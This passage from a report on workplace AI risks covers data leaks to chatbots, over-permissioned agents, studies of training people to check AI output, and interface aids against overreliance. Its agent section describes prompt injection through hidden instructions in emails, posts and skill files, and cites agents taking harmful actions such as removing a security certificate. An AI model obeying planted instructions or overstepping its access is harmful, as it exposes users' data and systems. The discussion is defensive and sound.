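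Security companies count how often staff send such material. Zscaler, which monitors its customers' internet traffic, recorded more than 410 million breaches of data rules involving ChatGPT in 2025, up 99% in a year (Infosecurity Magazine, *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*). Zscaler counted rule violations, not leaks or people, and it sells protection against the problem. Transfers of company data to AI tools of all kinds rose by 93% over the same period, so the rise in breaches may mostly reflect greater use rather than greater carelessness.

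To avoid this mistake, staff need to know only which tools and accounts their employer has approved, which information is confidential, and that deleting a name may not make a record anonymous. In a small town, a rare diagnosis and a date of birth can be enough to identify a patient.

But some people who know all this still upload confidential data. ITPro's *CISA's interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* describes how the acting head of the American cybersecurity agency uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" when ChatGPT was blocked for other staff in his department. None of the documents was classified, and the agency said he had permission to use the tool. Ignorance of security is an unlikely explanation for someone in that job. Automatic monitoring detected the uploads, which led to an internal review.

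Time pressure and the example set by managers may matter more than knowledge. In a survey by the security company BlackFog, 49% of workers admitted using AI tools at work without approval, and 69% of senior executives were happy to put speed before privacy in many cases. ITPro quotes a security analyst who blames pressure to work faster. In the Melbourne survey by Gillespie and colleagues, trained workers reported more careless or inappropriate use than untrained ones, which also suggests that teaching the rules may not be enough.

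The employer is therefore best placed to act. It can read the contract, which few individual users will do, and pay for an approved tool that can do the work its employees need. If it bans other tools without providing one, an employee with twenty reports to finish may use her own phone, where the company can't monitor what she uploads. A psychologist who works alone has to read the terms herself or keep patients' notes out of the tool, because she can't count on getting them back once she has sent them.

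### Agents with more access than the job needs

An accountant asks an AI agent to list the unpaid invoices in her inbox. The agent only needs to read messages from suppliers, but she connects her whole email account because that takes one click. The agent can now also read messages from clients, send email in her name and delete messages. She won't notice the extra access as long as the agent does what she asked.

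Extra access makes an agent's errors more harmful, but not more frequent. The best agent that Styles and Miller tested did harm in about 19 of every 1,000 tasks. If each of those errors were an email to the wrong person, an agent that can send email would send all 19, while one that can only write drafts would leave them for someone to catch. Mao and colleagues saw an agent remove a website's security certificate, which it could not have done with permission only to inspect the site.

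Other people can also exploit wide permissions. A language model receives the user's request and the documents it reads as one body of text, and it can't reliably distinguish authorized instructions from the rest. If a supplier's message contains an instruction to the agent, the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The sender can hide the instruction from the accountant, who may never open the message anyway because she gave the agent the job of reading her messages.

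The files that spread the invented package name show how readily agents act on text from strangers. They were *skills*, written instructions that an agent loads for a particular job. On the day Eriksen registered the name, the package had about 74 downloads, which he attributes to automatic scanners. It had 12 more over the next five days, which he believes came from agents following the files, though some may have come from curious people or other scanners. This wasn't prompt injection, because nobody had hidden the instruction or meant harm by it, but an attacker who had registered the name first could have run code on those computers.

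Moltbook's open database exposed agents to attack more directly. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Wiz warned that outsiders could have edited posts to add instructions for the agents that read them. Neither case shows how often such attacks succeed.

Users need to know that anything an agent reads can influence what it does. Eriksen recommends reviewing skills as carefully as code, which is good advice for a programmer but of limited use to an accountant. She can't check every message for hidden instructions without doing the agent's reading herself, but she can limit the consequences. An agent can leak a client's file to an attacker only if it can both open the file and send the contents out. If she removes either ability, a hidden instruction can't cause that leak, even if the agent acts on it.

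Vendors are best placed to offer narrow permissions and make them the default, and an employer's technical staff can give each agent its own account with limited access. Both limits work even when the model makes a mistake, whereas an instruction to be careful works only if the model follows it. But only the accountant knows exactly what today's job requires, and she can often set a limit without technical skill, for example by copying the suppliers' invoices into a new folder and giving the agent permission to read only that folder.

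## Training people to use and check the tools

Narrow permissions limit the harm an agent can do, but someone still has to judge its work, and employers often try to teach that with a course. In a fair test of the course, a random half of a group takes it, and then everyone judges the same mixture of right and wrong answers from a tool. Comparing people who chose to attend with those who didn't isn't enough, because careful people may be more likely to sign up, and neither is asking people afterwards whether the course helped. The test has to count both the wrong answers people accept and the right answers they reject, because a course can reduce the first number simply by making people suspicious of everything.

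Of the studies of language-model training below, only a small school experiment meets all these conditions. The study with the strongest results trained all its participants, so it had no untrained group for comparison.

### A trial in which everyone took the course

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial by Ihsan Qazi's team in Pakistan, which *Nature Health* later published. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the team gave 60 licensed physicians 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. All of them could consult the usual reference works, and a randomly assigned group could also consult GPT-4o. The 58 physicians who finished averaged 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

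All of these physicians had taken a course on language models before the trial. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required at least 10 hours of training in using GPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating output. Qazi's university, LUMS in Lahore, says the course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong. Because both groups had this training, the 27.5-point difference shows the effect of access to GPT-4o among trained physicians, not the effect of the training itself. The preprint nevertheless concludes that the result underscores "the critical need for AI education".

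Comparing this trial with the one by Goh and colleagues can't isolate the effect of training. American physicians in that trial had no training and gained only 2 points from GPT-4, but they also started from a much higher score. Without a model, physicians scored 43% in Pakistan and 74% in the United States. With one, they scored fairly close to each other, at 71% and 76%. Physicians who start at 43% have much more to gain from good advice, whether or not they have taken a course. The trials also used different model versions and took place in different years.

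GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even with training, they missed much of the help it could have given. But LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases. According to Qazi, these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances that the model seems to have missed. A course that taught physicians to copy the model would have raised their average score but made them do worse in those cases.

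To measure the effect of the course, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with and without the tool. Suppose training raised scores by 10 points among physicians with the tool and by 2 points among those without it. Then 2 of the 10 points would reflect a general benefit, such as practice at reasoning through cases, and the other 8 would come from using the tool better. The same team's later trial with planted errors, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, also had no untrained group.

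### A short lesson and a longer workshop

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomised the training. In October 2024, they gave pupils in their last year of Estonian high school eight mathematical puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four of the answers were wrong. Half the pupils first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, with screenshots of real mistakes. The others read only a general introduction that described ChatGPT's strengths. The full text took pupils about four minutes and the introduction about one.

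The analysis covers 36 pupils, who could accept ChatGPT's answer or reject it and choose from four others.

| | Pupils who read the lesson | Pupils who read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Accepted a right answer | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Made the right choice overall | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance, but the 18-point drop in right answers accepted was statistically significant. The last row is the average of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. It shows that pupils who had read the lesson made slightly worse decisions overall.

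Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made pupils generally averse to ChatGPT, because that should also have reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted. But the study had too few pupils to rule out a general aversion. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the lesson's effect on accepting wrong answers could be anywhere from a 27-point drop to a 13-point rise, so the true drop could be as large for wrong answers as for right ones. Such an aversion would also fit the finding that pupils who thought for longer accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones.

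The experiment also shows that doubting an answer helps little without the skill to work out the right one. In one puzzle, Tiit believes that his clock is five minutes fast and that the correct time is noon. The clock must therefore show 12:05, but ChatGPT reasoned that it must show 11:55. Half the pupils accepted its final answer, and of the 18 who rejected it, only one chose the right time. Across the four puzzles that ChatGPT got wrong, pupils rejected its answer 69 times and found the right one in 22 of those cases. That is 32%, hardly better than the 25% they would have got by guessing. The puzzles were meant for pupils four or five years younger.

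The length of the lesson may be to blame. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, and discussed common problems in the models' answers. Then they practised in small groups. Given a goal and a prompt, they predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer, and changed the prompt or asked another question if necessary. The exercises came from subjects other than science.

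Two days later, these pupils and a comparison group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils from the workshop used 51.5% of these poor prompts unchanged, compared with 66.7% in the comparison group. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the comparison group. They were also better at telling adequate answers from inadequate ones, and their final answers scored modestly higher. They used the good prompts about as often as the comparison group, so the workshop doesn't seem to have made them reject prompts regardless of quality.

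These results are more encouraging than the Estonian ones, but the evidence is weaker. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in their teachers and habits. Of the pupils who attended, 27 missed the test, which could have changed the average. A vague answer to a vague question may also be easier to notice than a confident mistake. The workshop was longer and more practical than the Estonian lesson, so the comparison can't show whether the time or the practice mattered more.

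Both studies give reasons to doubt that questionnaires can show whether a course worked. The Estonian pupils who read the full lesson reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it than the other group did, but their decisions were no better. In the French study, pupils' answers about their attitudes to AI and their own thinking habits did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. An employer who asks staff to rate a course may therefore learn only whether they liked it.

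### Training against sycophancy

A user can also cause a tool's mistake by telling it what she already believes. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether training could prevent this. They asked 60 adults with little chatbot experience, whose average age was 50, to rank items by their importance in imaginary survival situations. Participants ranked the items alone, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, then submitted a final version. They did this twice before the training and twice after it.

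All participants watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. A second video then gave one group five general tips for writing clear prompts. The other group learned to watch for the AI agreeing with them and received five tips for countering sycophancy, such as leaving personal assumptions out of prompts, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. The experiment compared these two kinds of training and had no untrained group.

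Participants' first rankings contained, on average, about two items that experts would have left out of the top six. The more of these items a ranking had, the more GPT-4o's recommendation contained. The special training did not change how many of these errors GPT-4o carried over into its advice, and participants' final rankings were no more accurate. However, GPT-4o became much less likely to put a wrong item at exactly the rank the user had given it. For example, if a user wrongly ranked a compass second, the model might move it to fifth, which no longer matches the user's ranking but still keeps the compass on the list.

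The abstract describes this as better advice, but in the reported analysis of advice quality, only the quality of the user's first ranking made a clear difference. The specially trained group also started with more mirroring than the other group, so some of its decline in mirroring may be a return to normal.

Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that the model may reuse what a user has written simply because it is in the conversation, even if it has no tendency to please. If so, asking for criticism will help less than withholding one's own answer until the model has given its answer. They have not yet analysed how many participants used the tips, so the result could mean that the tips don't work or that people watched the video but didn't follow them.

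### Teaching people where a tool fails

A course could teach people a tool's *failure patterns*, the kinds of question it often gets wrong, so that they know which answers to doubt. They can't learn this from a general warning that the tool makes mistakes. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Researchers test the model on many questions with known answers, look for what the failures have in common, turn each pattern into a rule about when not to use the model, and check whether people who learn the rules use the model better.

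Two measures show whether a pattern is worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of the model's errors that fall within the pattern. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

Suppose an accounting firm tests a tool on 1,000 tax questions and it gets 100 wrong. The firm finds three patterns that don't overlap.

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
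|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client has income in two countries | 40 | 40 | 40% | 1.0 |
| Answer needs a calculation | 50 | 350 | 50% | 0.14 |
| Client changed residence in a leap year | 5 | 1 | 5% | 5.0 |

The first pattern is the best one to teach. If staff answer those 80 questions without the tool, they avoid 40 of its 100 errors, and its error rate falls from 10% on all the questions to 6.5% on the rest. The second pattern contains more errors, but staff would have to give up 350 right answers to avoid 50 wrong ones. The third is almost always a reason for doubt, but it is so rare that people will forget it.

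Stringham and colleagues treated an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones, as high enough to teach users about, and they note that a hospital might choose a lower threshold. They applied the threshold to 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by required skill. GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded it on five skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o exceeded it on one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of the other 88.8% of GPT-4o's errors. Three versions of Claude exceeded the threshold on between four and seven skills, so a firm that changes its tool may need to retrain its staff.

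The patterns also have to be accurate, and people have to recognise them. The researchers asked models to find the known patterns, with mixed results. The simplest method, showing a model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, often came close. A more elaborate method from an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues (2023) missed important details.

Stringham and colleagues then taught 20 people where GPT-3.5-turbo was strong and weak. The participants, doctoral students in language technology and their friends, looked at the same 20 multiple-choice questions before and after the lesson and said whether they would use the model for each. Eighteen predicted its failures better afterwards, and the average gain was large. On questions about global facts, their accuracy rose from 13% to 87%. But on moral dilemmas it fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because participants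 applied descriptions that didn't fit the questions. The study had no control group, so part of the overall gain may come from seeing the questions a second time.

### Why better predictions may not give better answers

The earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues used the same kind of questions and lesson but measured *joint accuracy*, the share of questions that a person with the tool answers correctly. Teaching made no difference to joint accuracy. Stringham and colleagues did not measure it, so the two results come from different participants. The results are still compatible, because someone can know that an answer is probably wrong without being able to find the right one.

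Teaching someone when not to rely on a tool raises her score only if she then answers those questions better than the tool would have. Suppose a tool gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a user who accepts every answer also gets 70. After a lesson, she answers 30 of the questions herself. The tool would have got 20 of these wrong and 10 right, so she avoids two-thirds of its errors. Of the 70 answers she still accepts, 60 are right. If she gets 10 of her own 30 right, her total is still 70. If she gets 24 right, it rises to 84.

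The Estonian pupils, who found the right answer after only 32% of the mistakes they rejected, were in the first position. A tax specialist might be in the second. At work, someone who can't answer a question can often ask a colleague or tell the client that the answer needs more research. A test that requires an answer to every question gives no credit for this, so joint accuracy understates the value of knowing when a tool is likely to fail.

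### Practising with an aid that fails

Research on industrial automation more directly compares telling people about failures with letting them experience some. In a 2008 experiment reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automatic aid that raised the alarm when something went wrong and suggested a diagnosis. During training, some participants encountered faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others were only told that the aid might fail.

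Later, when the aid again failed to signal a fault, people who had experienced this in training relied less on the alarm and missed fewer faults. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and were just as likely to follow a wrong one. They had learned to watch for the kind of failure they had met. In another experiment from the same laboratory, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Participants then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but this did not protect them completely.

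Office work with a language-model tool involves both kinds of failure. A lawyer who has practised on briefs with invented cases may become good at looking up citations but no better at noticing that the leading case is missing. If the results from the plant carry over, a course needs examples of each kind of error that staff are likely to meet. This is a hypothesis to test, not an established rule, because the simulation had only 24 participants and none of them used a language model.

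Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the field in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But *Check the box!*, a paper about AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulator study in which participants who were taught about automation bias and urged to verify the system's output did better than the control group. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because training can reduce a bias without preventing it. If a course raises a checker's catch rate from 40% to 55%, the number of errors that get through falls by a quarter, from 60 in every 100 to 45.

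### A training day at a clothing company

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of teaching people to work with the Copilot assistant. The study took place at a training day for 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

Staff first worked in pairs on a plan for using AI in their department. One group could work however they liked, while the other had to meet online, discuss the plan aloud, and then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. Pairs assigned this procedure scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 for the others, and 26 of the 97 produced no document, compared with 4 of 97 in the other group. Many people never managed to follow the procedure. Of the 165 in that group who described what they did, 77 had been unable to meet their partner online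 and only 37 had met and used Copilot together.

Before the next task, the group that had worked freely learned about Copilot's features and how to write basic prompts. The other group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" and practised refining its answers over several exchanges. Each employee then wrote a response to concerns about AI, such as privacy and lost jobs. The thought-partner group scored an average of 18.1 out of 20 and the other group 17.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

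The researchers also report that 77% of documents from the thought-partner group received full marks, compared with 62% from the other group. They chose this comparison after seeing that most documents had the maximum score, and it leaves out people who handed in nothing, who made up 55% of the thought-partner group and 37% of the other. Counting everyone assigned to each group, 35% of the thought-partner group produced a document with full marks, compared with 39% of the other. The thought-partner group also had the afternoon session, just after struggling with the fixed procedure, so tiredness may explain part of the result in either direction.

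GPT-4o-mini marked the documents more generously than human markers, who gave the individual responses they checked an average of 11.8 out of 20. The marking scheme rewarded understanding, strategy and completeness but had no separate mark for accuracy, so a fluent document with an invented statistic could have scored well. The experiment can't show whether either kind of training helps people catch errors, but it does show that a prescribed way of working can do more harm than good when people have 30 minutes and an unreliable connection to their partner.

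### What a course should contain

Courses on language-model tools can teach facts about the tools, how to write prompts, or more about the subject of the work, and they can give practice at finding errors. These kinds of training address different causes of error.

| Content | What it can change | What it leaves unsolved | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about how tools fail | Whether people know that a check is needed | Which answers to doubt, and whether anyone does the check | Years for general facts, perhaps months for the faults of one model |
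| Prompting | What the tool produces | Errors that remain in the answer | Until the tools change |
| Practice with planted errors | Habits of checking | Kinds of error that the practice didn't include | Unknown |
| Knowledge of the subject | Whether people recognise an error and can correct it | Time and willingness to apply the knowledge | Years, if people keep using it |

Some people still lack facts about the tools that are easy to teach. But the Estonian experiment suggests that when people already know the tools make mistakes, more warnings may mainly lead them to reject good answers. Puppart and Aru recommend teaching where a tool is reliable as well as where it fails.

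Prompting is the easiest part of the training to demonstrate in a classroom, because a better prompt visibly changes the answer, but there is the least support for the idea that teaching it improves checking. In the consulting experiment, brief instruction in prompting did not help people with the task that GPT-4 got wrong. In the survival task, the instruction changed the model's ranking more than the participants' results.

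Practice with planted errors looks like the best use of limited course time. It has people do the checking they will have to do at work, and it shows them what share of the errors they catch, which a lecture can't. But the evidence for it comes from small experiments with industrial aids and from the French workshop, which included practice at judging answers but did not randomly assign participants.

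None of these studies taught domain knowledge, which takes too long for a workshop. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than beginners did, which suggests that domain knowledge matters. A course can still teach a small, relevant part of a subject. For example, someone who reviews prediction models needs to recognise label leakage more than she needs a degree in statistics, and an hour with examples from her own company might be enough to teach her that.

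A firm could test its own course with little extra work by training a randomly chosen half of its staff this month and the other half next month, and giving everyone the same test in between. Each person might check 30 pieces of real output, ten of them with planted errors. With 20 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference in catch rates of up to about 10 points, and more if some people are much better checkers than others, so the test would detect only a substantial improvement. The firm should also count how many of the 20 sound pieces people wrongly reject, and repeat the test some months later. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, and participants in several of the other studies took theirs on the same day, so these results provide little evidence of how long any benefit lasts.

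### What the authorities require

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, given the staff's experience and the setting in which they used the systems. It did not specify a syllabus, number of hours or test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy training. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so guides written for the original Article 4 may be out of date, and employers should check their duties against the amended text.

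The American approach is voluntary. In February 2026 the Department of Labor published a framework for AI literacy that covers how AI works, what people can use it for, and how to direct it, evaluate its output and use it responsibly. People are unlikely to become good at evaluating output without practising on examples that contain errors, so an afternoon of slides probably isn't enough, even if it covers all five topics.

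## Designing interfaces that help users notice errors

People may have forgotten a training course by the time they need it, but a warning or link on the screen is there whenever they read an answer. A fair test of these aids, like a fair test of a course, has to measure how many wrong answers people accept, how many right answers they reject, and how much time the aid takes.

### Disclaimers and doubtful words

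The simplest aid is a fixed line under every answer that reminds people to verify it. A more elaborate one colours the words to which the model assigned a low probability as it wrote, so that readers look at them more closely.

Bo, Wan and Anderson compared these aids in an experiment with 400 Americans (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 2025). Each person answered two hard logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was wrong about half the time. One randomly chosen group saw plain advice, a second saw the same advice with a disclaimer, and a third saw it with doubtful words marked in pink or red. A fourth group saw only the reasoning and had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

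| | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Doubtful words coloured | 38% | 48% |
| Conclusion left out | 37% | 42% |

Only the disclaimer group made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the evidence that the disclaimer helped is thin. The improvement on a combined measure of the two was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the researchers ran a dozen tests of that measure, so one such result could easily be chance. The disclaimer brought no clear overall improvement on a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids they considered. In one experiment they cite, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often the students took its advice. People may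 also stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes, and a ten-minute experiment is too short to show whether they do.

The coloured words made people follow wrong advice less often. They also seemed to make people reject correct advice more often, though that increase could be due to chance. The net effect depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose someone disagrees with a tool 100 times and the tool is right in 80 of those cases. At the rates in the table, she would make the wrong decision 38 times with plain advice and 46 times with coloured words.

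One problem is that the probability applies to the word, not the claim. A model that could equally well write "began" or "started" gives each a fairly low probability, though the sentence is true either way. It may also give a high probability to every word of a popular misconception. Bo and colleagues did not tell participants how the program chose the colours, and participants who saw the colours rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

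A tool can also express doubt in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people were less likely to follow wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing. This helps only if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong, but the usual way of scoring models rewards them for guessing confidently.

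### Links to sources

Links make evidence quicker to find, but readers still have to open them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, using answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

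| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. The overall scores are close to what guessing would give because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

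Links to sources improved decisions both when Theta was right and when it was wrong. When answers came without an explanation, adding links cut the share of wrong answers accepted by ten percentage points, the largest drop in the table. But people opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and didn't open them. Those who opened links also took about twice as long over each question. Since people chose whether to click, those who did may have been more careful or suspicious to begin with.

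An unopened link can also reassure people without good reason. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Some participants said the presence of links made an answer more credible.

The experiment was probably a best case for links, because the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, the cited document often did not support the claim. A tool could help by opening the source at the cited passage and showing it beside the claim. Readers would not have to search for the passage, but they would still have to judge whether it supports the claim, which can require expertise, as it does when the source is a court ruling.

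Some wrong answers also contradicted themselves, which readers could notice without checking a source. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contained such contradictions. People accepted 70% of those answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The difference is based on three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest that tools could highlight contradictions. That seems worth testing, since people accepted most of the self-contradictory answers.

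### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In the same experiment, an explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. It also made them less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, 65% of people who saw no explanation said they would ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who saw one.

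Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a reason why explanations sometimes help anyway, based partly on maze experiments. As Welzel and Vincent summarise it, people use an explanation to catch errors only if doing so is easier or more worthwhile than trusting the tool. Suppose a tool says that a maze leads to exit B. To check this, a person has to solve the maze. If the tool also draws its route, she can see in a few seconds whether the line crosses a wall. A paragraph about why exit B is likely wouldn't save her any work.

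Both kinds of explanation occur in office work. An analyst might need 20 minutes to redo a calculation. If the tool lists the invoices it added up, she might be able to check the total in five minutes, so the check is more likely to be worth her time. If the tool instead gives a page of argument for a sales forecast, and the argument would take her 25 minutes to verify, she would do better to spend 20 minutes making her own forecast. If she doesn't have 20 minutes, she will probably accept the tool's forecast, which the argument makes look better supported.

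The explanation also doesn't need to describe how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can give people unjustified confidence if it doesn't match the model's process. Such a mismatch matters little for the maze, because the route is either open or blocked regardless of how the tool found it. But when an agent describes how it compared forty contracts, the reader may take the description as evidence of careful work, so its accuracy matters a great deal.

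A study of radiologists seems to be a counterexample. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice and added none.

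Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct errors, but their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed its reasoned diagnosis in 30% of cases and its bare diagnosis in 25% to 31%, so the reasoning didn't make them noticeably better at resisting errors than the bare diagnosis did. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare diagnosis), which accounts for some of the gain. A gain remained after adjusting for this statistically, but the reasoning had no significant effect in cases where all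 three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong.

The list of five diagnoses did the most harm. In the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time, although the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of them. The researchers suggest that such a list looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. To use it well, a radiologist has to compare all five conditions with the images, which may be as much work as making the diagnosis without it.

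### Answering before seeing the advice

A designer can also make people think before they accept an answer, for example by delaying the advice or asking for the user's own answer first. Researchers call such designs *cognitive forcing*. Buçinca and colleagues tested several of them on decisions about nutrition. According to Welzel and Vincent, the designs reduced overreliance, but people found the system less usable and less satisfying.

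Users who write down their own answer before seeing the tool's have something to compare it with. This could be particularly useful for catching omissions, because nothing in the tool's output marks them. A physician who has already written down four possible diagnoses can see when the tool's list leaves one out.

But having people answer before they see advice isn't enough. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone did this, and people with plain advice still abandoned their own answer for a wrong one in 56% of cases. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it didn't measure how much answering first helped.

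Committing to an answer first can also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came early, but hardly helped once physicians had formed their own hypotheses. Asking users to answer first therefore makes most sense where the tool is often wrong and errors have serious consequences. For routine work with a reliable tool, it may mostly slow users down.

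Leaving out the conclusion has a similar drawback. In the jar task, people given incomplete advice had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. When the advice was better than their own estimate, only 67% of them moved towards it at all, compared with 91% of people who saw the full advice. They also took much longer. Some apparently decided that working out the advice wasn't worth the effort.

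### A traffic light for physicians

A signal that appears only on doubtful answers could save users effort by showing them which answers to check. Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal in a randomised trial with 72 physicians, all with training in AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three of the cases, as in their earlier trial.

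The control group saw the advice alone. The other group also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which reminded physicians that it makes mistakes and gave them a rough idea of how often. The other was a traffic light with a numerical rating, which changed from case to case. According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the advice, and the program averaged the ratings. GPT-5.1 had also supplied the advice. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

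Reviewers who didn't know each physician's group graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in June 2026, and it has not yet been peer reviewed.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was flawed. In the earlier trial, planted errors lowered the average over six cases by 14 points, so the cues may have recovered about half of a loss that size, though that trial involved a different model and different physicians. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

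### Would the light catch real errors?

The planted errors were probably easier for the light to flag than a model's own errors would be. A researcher changed the advice, so GPT-5.1 was rating a recommendation it might never have made. When a model makes its own mistake, it has usually given the wrong answer a high probability, and other models trained on much of the same text may do the same.

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 80%. The three models rate a planted error at 20%, 30% and 40%, which gives an average of 30% and a red light. If GPT-5.1 instead makes a mistake of its own, it might rate it at 95%, while a second model that makes the same mistake rates it at 90% and the third rates it at 70%. The average is then 85%, so the light is orange. Sound advice would get the same colour unless all three models rated it at 100%. These ratings are invented, but researchers could find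 the real ones without recruiting physicians, by collecting cases that ChatGPT gets wrong and counting how often the light turns red.

Oddly, a less accurate tool triggers fewer warnings, because the threshold for the red light is the tool's own accuracy. If the average confidence is 75%, the light is red for a tool that is right 80% of the time but orange for one that is right 60% of the time.

Errors were also much more common in the trial than they should be in a clinic. A warning light might turn red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, as in the trial, the light would turn red 450 times, and only 50 of those would be false alarms. If 5% were wrong, it would turn red 135 times, and 95 of those would be false alarms. Physicians who find nothing wrong with seven in ten flagged recommendations may start to ignore the light,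 even though it is no less accurate than before.

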